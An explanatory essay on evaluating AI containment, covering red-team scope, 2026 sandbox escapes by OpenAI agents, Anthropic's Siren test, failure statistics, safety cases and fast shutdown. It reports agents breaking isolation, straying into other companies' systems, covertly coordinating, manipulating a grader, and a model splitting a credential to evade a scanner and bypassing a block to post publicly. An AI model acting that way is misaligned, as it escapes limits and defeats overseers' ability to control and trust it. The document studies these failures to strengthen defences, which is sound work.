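Owners can have someone attack the whole box to look for weaknesses that several layers share. In red-teaming, people or AI agents attack a system with its owner's permission. OpenAI defined it in 2024 as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", according to VentureBeat. OpenAI had more than 100 outside red-teamers examine its model GPT-4 before release. When red-teamers test a containment boundary, they attack whatever separates the model from the world, and the model's answers matter only if they help it get out.

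One successful attack disproves a containment claim, but a failed attack could mean either that the containment is sound or that the attackers overlooked something.

### Setting the terms of an attack

The scope of a test should match the claim being tested. If keepers say that a system will have no effect outside its room, testers need permission to attack the power supply and the operators' console as well as the software. Owners often have reasons to leave things out of a test. They don't own the electricity company's equipment, for example, and a test that shuts down the cooling is expensive. Each exclusion leaves part of the claim untested, so an evaluator should read the list of exclusions before the results.

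Attacking a system without its owner's permission may be a crime, and owners can permit tests only on their own systems. Human testers sign contracts and usually keep to them, but AI agents may exceed their permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of agents that strayed from a security test into other companies' systems. Some recognised that they were probably exceeding their permission and carried on, while others refused to take part. A test with AI attackers therefore needs a separate boundary outside the one under attack. This outer boundary can be crude, such as a building with no external network, because the box doesn't have to do useful work during the test.

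Testers may know only what a stranger could find out, or they may have the design documents, the source code and the passwords. A contained AI already runs inside the box and may know the technical literature, so testers who stand in for it should know at least as much.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has had access of this kind. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of safeguards, versions of models with some restrictions removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for danger. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the institute could test others separately. The tests concerned biological misuse, but the method suits a box with several layers. If testers must break the inner wall to reach the outer one, a strong inner wall leaves the outer one untested, which can be avoided by starting some testers just inside each wall.

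The same method can test OpenAI's principle that one compromised service should not be enough to reach the internet. The owner can hand testers control of a service and see how far they get.

Owners should also decide beforehand what counts as a finding. To test a claim of "no information out", they could put a random 20-bit number inside the box and ask the testers to get it to a colleague outside. A guess would be right about once in a million tries, so a correct number is strong evidence of a channel. To test a claim of "no effect outside", they need to record what nearby devices do. Crossing a single layer should count too, even if the next layer holds, because it shows that the box has one fewer working barrier than the owners assumed in their safety argument.

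A finding is useful only if it reaches someone who can stop the run. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant such activity was, and the tests resumed.

### The escapes of July and September 2026

In July 2026, during security tests, OpenAI's models got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September another OpenAI model got past its isolation through a supporting service that had stayed reachable for a different purpose.

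Both boundaries had undergone some testing before they failed. OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox that failed in July, but the models got through by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI then strengthened its research environment and attacked it in further tests. It announced the improvements on 18 August, and the September escape came 33 days later. Kahn reports that OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network controls, paused training again, and promised more red-teaming before restarting.

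The September case resembles the thought experiment in two respects. The designers had not intended the service to carry the model's messages out, and something outside responded to those messages. The receiver was a network service, so it needed no preparation.

The case differs from the thought experiment in other respects. The model had many tools and a working network beside it, whereas the thought experiment closes or supervises every planned route. It could also try something, see the result and try again. The route ran through ordinary software, so the escape provides little evidence about channels such as radio noise or heat. The model was not a superintelligence, which makes the case more worrying for software boundaries, since a more capable system in the same box would presumably have found the same route.

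Neither escape was complete. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breaking out, which has happened, from full escape, which he described in October as still hypothetical. OpenAI moved to shut the agents down in July once it discovered what they were doing. An evaluator should still record both escapes as containment failures, because the claim was that the models could not reach the internet at all.

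### OpenAI's attack on its own research environment

In October OpenAI described a large programme of attacks on the environment where it trains and evaluates its most advanced models. The attackers were its own strongest models, which it gave a great deal of computing power. They found three kinds of weakness:

- ways out of virtual machines that engineers had specially hardened;
- new paths to the internet;
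- ways for agents on supposedly isolated tasks to communicate.

The messages two agents passed through a shared processor cache belong to the last kind. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) adds that agents got into restricted networks.

An independent test supports the same conclusion. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester at the security company Trail of Bits who set the model GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The model escaped often enough to confirm the tester's suspicion that it would. Such a machine has "too much attack surface", meaning too many features that an attacker can try to exploit, and even giving it a display adds more.

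OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences, including the stored web pages that replaced live internet access. It had already begun to reduce standing privileges, which are access rights that programs hold permanently, even when they don't need them. Removing an access right, like removing a service, also blocks routes that the attackers missed.

The most reassuring result was that no path to the internet was easy to exploit while staying hidden from the company's monitors. Paths that are difficult to exploit or visible to the monitors could still exist. Later models may easily exploit a path that was difficult for the models that did the testing. A path that monitors can see is safe only if somebody acts before the damage is done, and a message of a few bits takes very little time to send. The result also doesn't cover what agents inside the environment can pass to each other.

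All three kinds of weakness lie in computers and networks, so the findings have no bearing on emanations.

### Whether a model can get out, and whether it tries

Red-teamers are told to escape, but a contained system may not be trying to. Anthropic built a test called Siren to measure how often its Claude models leave a sandbox when nobody has asked them to. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the test. The models were given routine tasks in sandboxes that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Once outside, they misbehaved far less often than earlier models.

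Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made models reach outside it up to 96 percent less often. OpenAI saw a similar effect when it studied the July incident. Its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software.

These measures change what a model is inclined to do but leave the holes open. They are valuable for today's models, but an evaluator who assumes the worst about the system's motives can't count them towards containment. Some risk remains even with a cooperative model. If an excursion rate of one third fell by 96 percent, to about 1.3 percent, the chance of at least one excursion over 100 equally tempting tasks would still be about three in four.

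The difference between ability and inclination also affects how to interpret a red-team test that finds no escape. AI attackers may fail because the sandbox is sound, because they lack the skill, or because they did not try very hard. Testing them in deliberately weakened sandboxes helps to separate these explanations. If an attacker cannot escape a sandbox with a known hole, its failure to escape one without a known hole is no evidence that the second sandbox is sound.

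### What a clean series of attacks can show

Suppose that testers make 300 independent attempts to get out of a box and all of them fail. Let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that fits the result reasonably well, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean attempts the bound is 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

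The 95 percent describes how the method performs. If the true rate were 1 percent or more, a clean series of 300 would happen at most about one time in twenty. This doesn't mean the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 1 percent, because that probability also depends on how likely the evaluator thought a leaky box was before the test.

A bound on one attempt can look much better than it is. The box has to hold on every later run, so the evaluator needs the chance of at least one failure over the whole period. For 100 later runs like the tests, the figures are:

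| Clean attempts | Bound on failure per run | Bound on at least one failure in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Human teams could hardly make 30,000 serious attempts, but AI agents could. This is one of the main benefits of automated red-teaming.

If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the bound would be about 1.6 percent. Even after repairing the fault, the owner couldn't discard that attempt and claim 1 percent again. The repaired box would need a new series of tests, because the repair might have introduced faults or turned attackers towards routes they had ignored. In early July 2026, for example, OpenAI blocked a known route and rebuilt the affected service, and within days its agents had found other ways to reach the internet.

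The rule also requires the attempts to be independent. Three hundred runs of one model with the same instructions may amount to ten approaches repeated thirty times each. If repeating an approach adds no information, the evaluator has only ten clean trials, for which the exact bound is 26 percent.

The July incident shows a less obvious way to lose independence. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work alone, but they found ways to share discoveries and continue where others had stopped. Tests of isolated agents would have underestimated what they could do together. Once one agent finds a way out and tells the rest, the failure rate can jump from nearly zero to nearly one.

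Finally, the trials have to resemble the later runs. The security evaluation behind the July incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 were 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents that drove the incident had also used an unusually large amount of reasoning. An evaluator who had run 300 clean trials on easy tasks at ordinary effort would have calculated an upper limit of 1 percent, from a sample that lacked the conditions that produced the escape. Tests should include tasks with no legitimate solution and allow runs as long as the longest the keepers plan.

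### Counting the faults that appeared once

The rule of three applies when testers find nothing. When they find many faults, how often the same faults recur gives a clue to how many are left. The search is probably running out of faults it can find if almost every run turns up faults that earlier runs found, but not if new ones keep appearing.

Alan Turing worked out a way to use this clue while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

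N₁/n

where n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

In an invented example, 2,000 test runs each reveal at most one fault, and 12 faults appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next run will reveal a new fault is 12/2,000, or 0.6 percent. If a run chosen at random from the 2,000 had come last, it would have revealed a new fault only if it was one of the 12 whose fault appeared in no other run. If the runs are interchangeable, the next run should be about as likely to reveal a new fault as one chosen this way.

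The formula doesn't use faults that appeared hundreds of times. They may be the most urgent to repair, but they are little help in estimating what the testers haven't seen. Twelve is a small count, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1 percent.

The estimate gives the chance of a new fault on the next run, but not the number of faults still in the box. A thousand faults that each appear once in 170,000 runs would together produce the same 0.6 percent chance as a single fault that appears once in 170 runs. The single fault would almost certainly have turned up in the 2,000 runs already done, so many rare faults are the more likely explanation. In another 2,000 runs, the testers should expect at most about 12 new faults, since the chance falls as they find more.

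The formula also treats every fault alike. If 11 of the 12 faults let an agent read a harmless log file and one let it control the server, the evaluator would want to know which kind the next fault is likely to be, but couldn't learn that from the count.

The Good-Turing estimate helps the owner of a long automated testing programme decide whether to continue or stop. If the last thousand runs found thirty new faults, it would be too early to publish a safety claim. A low estimate, however, shows only that these attackers, using these methods, have found nearly all the faults they can.

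### When the contained system is better than its testers

Both calculations assume that the contained system will make attempts like the testers', with similar skill and at random. A superintelligence would violate all of these assumptions, and running more trials would not correct for that.

Another invented case shows how large the error could be. Suppose a way out requires three separate discoveries, and a tester has a 1 in 20 chance of making each one in any attempt. The tester would then make all three in an average of 1 attempt in 8,000. A series of 300 attempts would have a 96 percent chance of producing no escapes, in which case the rule of three would put the upper bound on the escape rate at 1 percent. A more capable system with a 9 in 10 chance of making each discovery would escape from the same box on 73 percent of its attempts.

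Good-Turing fails in the same case. The testers would probably never see the fault, so it would not be among the 12 that appeared once. The estimate covers only faults the testers could find, and a superintelligence would be dangerous because it could exploit others. The evolved circuits described earlier show that some effects don't occur to experts at all.

The contained system also chooses when to act. Testers make hundreds of attempts, and the evaluator can see most of them fail. A system might instead wait for the right moment, which is the possibility that undermined Turchin's calculation. It might study a flaw for months using only the software it is allowed to run, and its first visible attempt could succeed. A year of quiet operation would then be no evidence of safety, because the system would not yet have tried to escape.

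Keepers can partly make up for the gap in ability between testers and the contained system by giving testers advantages the system will not have, such as the full source code, the monitors' alert thresholds, and far more time and computing power. A weaker attacker with a million attempts may find a fault that a stronger one would find in ten. Extra attempts help a great deal when the attacker can recognise partial progress, but very little when finding the fault requires an idea it is unable to have.

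Engineers can measure how well testers find faults by planting some. Suppose they hide 20 faults in a copy of the box and the testers find 15. If the same testers found 30 genuine faults, a rough estimate is that those are also three quarters of the total, so ten are still undiscovered. That estimate is too low if the planted faults are easier to find than the genuine ones. They probably are, because engineers can only plant faults they have thought of.

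Keepers can also run the same test with a series of models, from weak to strong. If the strongest model finds many faults that the others missed, there is no reason to suppose that the next model would find no new ones. If the last few models all find the same faults, there is stronger evidence that the box is secure, although a much more capable model could still find others.

Some tests avoid the problem because their results don't depend on how ingenious the contained system is. If engineers measure how much a wall weakens a radio signal, the result is the same whether the wall contains a calculator or a superintelligence, provided that the system can't alter the wall. Keepers therefore have a practical reason to rely on physical separation wherever they can, and to use attack tests mainly to look for mistakes in how people built it.

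### Cotra's losing battle

Ajeya Cotra, of the AI testing organisation METR, thinks companies put too much weight on the boundary. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports her view that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the July incident with her colleague Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

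Cotra argues that a company can harden its sandboxes, but in six months its agents will be much more capable, and if they want the same things as the July agents, they will look as hard as they can for holes. The July agents wanted high scores, and Cotra was surprised by how obsessively they thought about the system that graded them. After they had the answers, they kept coordinating and turned to understanding and manipulating the scorer. She compared this to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to swap it. She wants laboratories, researchers and governments to develop the science and minimum standards that would leave models with no motive to cheat.

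The argument is strong for software boundaries. The September escape came barely a month after OpenAI announced its improvements, and the October tests revealed ways out of hardened machines. The argument is weaker for physical barriers such as a missing cable, as are Turchin's doubts. A model's motives are also hard to verify, so evaluators still need containment that would hold if the model still wanted to cheat. Better training reduces the need for containment but doesn't replace it.

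OpenAI had given its answer on 18 August, before Cotra's remark appeared. It expects models to soon do most security work, "including defending against other models", so that its safeguards improve as fast as the models they restrain. Its red-teaming already works this way, and it is investing in models that continuously test its boundaries.

Defenders have advantages in such a contest. They can read all the source code, start before the new model exists, and remove whatever they don't need. A defending model as good as the contained one, with more time, should find most of what the contained one would find. AI systems have also drafted repairs for flaws they discovered, for example in the Linux kernel, so defenders need not fall behind on repairs.

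When a new model first runs, the strongest model that defenders can trust is its predecessor, so the boundary has to withstand something more capable than anything that has tested it. The gap is small if models improve gradually, but it could be very large if a superintelligence arrived in one step. Defenders could close the gap by having the new model test its own boundary, but then they would depend on it to report every fault honestly, and it might be able to escape through a single fault it concealed.

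Cotra's investigation faced a similar problem. The agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning, far too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the investigators don't believe it deceived them but can't confirm that.

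## Deciding whether to rely on the containment

An evaluator who has examined a box has a list of channels, the capacity of each, perhaps a proof about the kernel, and the results of some attacks. Somebody still has to judge whether this evidence justifies switching the system on, and for what use.

Engineers in dangerous industries set out that judgement as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, built to withstand criticism, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable. Its main claim is one that some observation could prove false. Supporting arguments break this claim into smaller ones that would together establish it, and each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a measurement, a proof or a record of inspections.

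A good case also lists the doubts that could defeat it, which safety engineers call defeaters. Some are reasons to think a claim is false, such as a tester getting a secret number out of the room. Others are reasons to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, accurate measurements of an idle computer's radio noise may be little help in predicting its noise under load.

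### A case for a hundred bits a day

Suppose the owners claim that, for the next 30 days, their model cannot send more than 100 bits a day out of the facility. The figures in this example are invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned answers carry at most 60 bits a day | A filter releases one of seven answers or a refusal, 20 times a day, on a fixed schedule | Keepers ask extra questions when work is urgent |
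| Radio signals carry at most 13 bits a day | Measurements of the shielding | Somebody runs a new cable through the wall |
| Sound, light, heat, slow magnetic fields and the power line carry at most 20 bits a day in total | Measured capacities, added together | The model drives the equipment harder than the engineers did |
| People and objects leaving the site carry nothing more | Searches, with two guards at every exit | Both guards accept the same excuse |
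| No other route exists | A search of the software, a list of physical routes, and failed attacks | An undiscovered channel: **unresolved** |

The first three limits add up to 93 bits, which leaves seven to spare.

The radio limit shows how physical evidence can support a claim about any sender. Suppose that, without shielding, the signal reaching a receiver would be as strong as the background noise over a bandwidth of one megahertz. By Shannon's formula, it could carry up to a million bits per second. If shielding weakens the signal by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, and leaves the noise unchanged, the capacity falls to about 12 bits a day. This calculation does not depend on the sender's intelligence. But with 90 decibels of shielding, the capacity would be about 125 bits a day, which exceeds the limit for the whole facility. The openings that AI racks need could easily reduce the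 shielding by those ten decibels.

Nobody can calculate a rate for an undiscovered channel, so the seven spare bits can't be treated as an allowance for it. It might carry seven bits or seven million. The evaluator can either limit the claim to the listed routes, which is easy to defend but isn't what the owners wanted to know, or keep the full claim and state how likely it is that an unlisted route breaks the limit.

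Suppose the evaluator is 99 percent confident in each of the first four smaller claims and 80 percent confident that no unlisted route breaks the limit. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the whole claim is about 77 percent. Raising the first four to 99.9 percent would raise that only to about 80 percent, so more work on the listed channels would add little. The owners would do better to remove equipment the box doesn't need or to shorten the run.

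Whether 77 percent is enough depends on how much harm a failure could do. It might be plenty for a weak model that could at worst leak something embarrassing, but it would be far too low for a superintelligence with a responsive device nearby. In that situation, the owners might make a separate case for "no effect outside" by inspecting every possible receiver, since an undiscovered emission would weaken that claim less.

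### OpenAI's guidelines for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. OpenAI applied the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models escaped onto the internet. OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

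OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and did not claim that its own documents already amounted to full ones. It acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. A new model may do things its predecessor never did, which would make the predecessor's test results much less useful.

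That difficulty affects some parts of a containment case more than others. A wall still weakens a radio signal by the same amount after a new model arrives, so engineers could support the radio limit about as rigorously as a claim about a reactor's concrete. They couldn't support claims about software flaws or what a guard will believe as rigorously.

In the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 writes that OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines ask for evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring. For containment, OpenAI wants several layers of security, continuous red-teaming, and records of agents' activity that nobody can alter afterwards. Once the training team has written the safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety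 and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI pauses every affected run under a plan prepared in advance.

The dissent report is well suited to the last row of the table, because people who have spent months on a list of channels are badly placed to notice what is missing from it. It works only if the dissenter feels free to write it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's oversight bodies after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff. Wang had helped lead its safety-case programme. They called the freedom to work closely with outside experts, without fear, "an essential safety mechanism", and reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The letter gives one side of a dispute over their dismissal.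 Still, every reviewer with a veto in 卜's account works for the company whose run they would stop, which is a good reason to want outside reviewers as well.

Outsiders also need to know the standard. The post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* criticised an earlier OpenAI rule for models with critical hacking abilities. The rule halted development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet its standard for that level. The post called this circular because OpenAI had never published the standard, so it could follow the process perfectly and the public would still learn nothing. It proposed publishing the criteria before making the decision. Publishing a limit of 100 bits a day before anyone takes a measurement would do this, though somebody would still have to justify the number.

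OpenAI has since called for shared rules requiring each laboratory to show that its safeguards are adequate before its systems pass agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a laboratory would pass the safety check.

### Noticing a failure and stopping it

Because it is uncertain whether the containment would prevent an escape, evaluators also want to know how long a failure would last. A flawed barrier can still be useful if it delays the system long enough for people to notice and stop the attempt.

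OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that gives a sense of the delays involved. A model built to work alone for long periods was told to post its results only to an internal chat service, but the benchmark it was working on told participants to post them to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up when it did. This one searched for a way around the block for about an hour, found a vulnerability and posted its results to GitHub. Monitors that spotted the search at once and stopped the run within half an hour would have prevented the escape despite the faulty sandbox.

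OpenAI adopted a new rule for high-priority alerts in August 2026. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that such an alert pages the security and research teams, who must pause the activity that triggered it unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of the September escape, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the August rule, the run should have ended within about 45 minutes of the escape.

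OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system the company now uses to stop models. The system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. If Control Room goes down, model output stops too. This is the right default after a failed shutdown, because a fault in the stopping system now ends the run instead of letting it continue. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that training jobs stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

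How much a fast stop helps depends on the channel. The next table shows how much data channels of various speeds could carry in the times OpenAI has reported. The first row uses the fastest published rate for heat, and the last uses the published rate for a power line.

| Rate | 35 seconds | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits an hour | Less than 1 bit | 2 bits | 20 bits |
| 1 bit a second | 35 bits | 900 bits | 9,000 bits |
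| 100 bits a second | 3,500 bits | 90,000 bits | 900,000 bits |
| 1,000 bits a second | 35,000 bits | 900,000 bits | 9 million bits |

The 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to stop the job. If the alert and its acknowledgement still took 18 minutes, the whole failure would last about 18 and a half minutes, compared with up to 2 hours 48 minutes in September. That is about nine times shorter, a much smaller improvement than going from two and a half hours to 35 seconds. At 1 bit a second, a channel could send four 256-bit encryption keys in that time. The facility in the sketch would exceed its daily limit of 100 bits in under two minutes, long before the alert.

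To assess emanations, an evaluator should also check whether the machine stops computing or only stops producing answers, because it gives off heat and radio noise as long as it computes.

An unnoticed channel triggers no alert, so it carries information until the run ends. At 1 bit a second, that comes to about 2.6 million bits over 30 days. Keepers can reliably limit such a channel only by scheduling a stop in advance and keeping to it whatever the monitors report.

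Monitors might still catch the sender preparing to use a channel they don't know about. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's system inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and passes anything odd to automated investigators. The investigators look for attempts to bypass safeguards, among other things, so they could notice the planning without knowing which physical effect the model planned to use. But 卜 reports that the guidelines ask monitors to catch known types of misbehaviour, and a superintelligence might prepare in ways nobody has seen.

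When a scanner blocked a command from OpenAI's long-running model because the command contained a login credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the command ran. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to avoid the scanner. A system that wanted to escape would be less open about it. OpenAI responded by monitoring whole sequences of actions, and when it replayed a small set of the model's earlier misbehaviour, the new monitor caught considerably more of it than before. OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be of low severity. The replay used only failures that the company already knew about, so it is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch new ones.

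Stopping a model also can't retrieve what it has already sent. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had seen the method and used it in later record-setting entries. One came from Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which had read the post and credited it. The information was harmless, and nobody had arranged for anyone to receive it.

### When a case expires

The case for relying on containment weakens over time, even if nothing visibly goes wrong. A steady leak adds up, people change the equipment by replacing fans, moving racks and adding cables, and researchers publish new channels. A clean record with one model is also poor evidence about its successor. OpenAI's sandbox held earlier models for as long as they tried to get past it, but failed in an hour against a more persistent one.

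Training makes this worse, because the system can become more capable during the 30 days that the case covers, so the attacker tested on the first day may be weaker than the one in the box on the last day. Keepers could repeat the tests at intervals, and stop if the newest version finds a fault that earlier versions missed. OpenAI was more cautious in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models, studied their behaviour and validated its safeguards.

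A decision to rely on containment should specify the system, its permitted use and the date permission ends. It should also list the events that end permission early, such as a new cable through the shielding or an attack that gets past one layer. An evaluator who cannot support the full claim about containment might still approve a shorter run or a less capable model.

### Three positions on what containment can do

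People with very different views of containment might all accept the hundred-bit case for one of today's weaker models, but they would disagree about a superintelligence.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater are the most hopeful. They think that safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits might "deny, delay, and expose" hostile actions even by a superintelligence. Each added defence makes the attacker use more time, computing power or energy and makes detection more likely. Armstrong's trust in walls is similar. The best reason for this view is that some limits, like the one on radio signals in the sketch, hold however intelligent the sender is. Its weakness is that such limits support only narrow claims, since a facility could keep to 100 bits a day and one of those bits could still do serious harm.

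A prototype that survived long attacks by well-equipped people who knew its design would strengthen the hopeful view. An attack that got information out of a finished, measured facility through a kind of physical channel nobody had listed would badly weaken it. So would evidence that shielded rooms lose much of their protection within a few months of use.

Turchin and Yampolskiy think containment may hold systems near human level for a while, which would give people time, but will not hold a superintelligence. People can test a boundary only against attackers that exist, so the evidence gets weaker as the contained system becomes more capable than those attackers. OpenAI's long-running model fits this view, since it needed only more persistence than its predecessors to get out.

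Testing increasingly capable models in the same box would give good evidence for or against relying on containment, depending on whether they keep finding new faults. For physical barriers, pessimists also need to explain how greater intelligence would help a system get past them. Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain this, because it concerns checking programs.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence cannot be both safely contained and useful enough to matter, because somebody like Alice would have to carry out plans she couldn't check. If they are right, safety has to come from the system's motives. Cotra also wants more work on motives, though her reason is that agents that want to cheat will keep finding holes in software. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect anyone to make a superintelligence's motives safe in time, and their book argues against building one at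 all.

Competition is another reason to expect that owners will weaken a strict box even if it works. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi predicted that people will take the human out of the loop once the human no longer contributes. But thezvi expected the same pressure to hand over autonomy even if people solved alignment, so safe motives would not be enough to keep humans in charge either.

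People can now test the claim that a contained system must be useless. OpenAI's long-running model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians can check a disproof without trusting its author, and nobody has to build anything to benefit from it. A written proof would far exceed the limit of 100 bits a day, so the owners would need to either raise the limit or put a checker inside the box that released only its verdict. More results like this would weaken the claim for mathematics. To weaken it for medicine or engineering, people would need to show that they could check a contained system's designs well enough to build them safely.

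Relying on a system's motives requires separate evidence. Researchers could train some models to hide bad motives and test whether a second team, which isn't told which models these are, can identify them. If the second team succeeded even with models more capable than the ones it uses as tools, owners could reasonably relax some of the containment. If it kept failing, owners would have no sound basis for trusting a system's motives, and strict containment would be more valuable, even if it limited the system to a few kinds of work.
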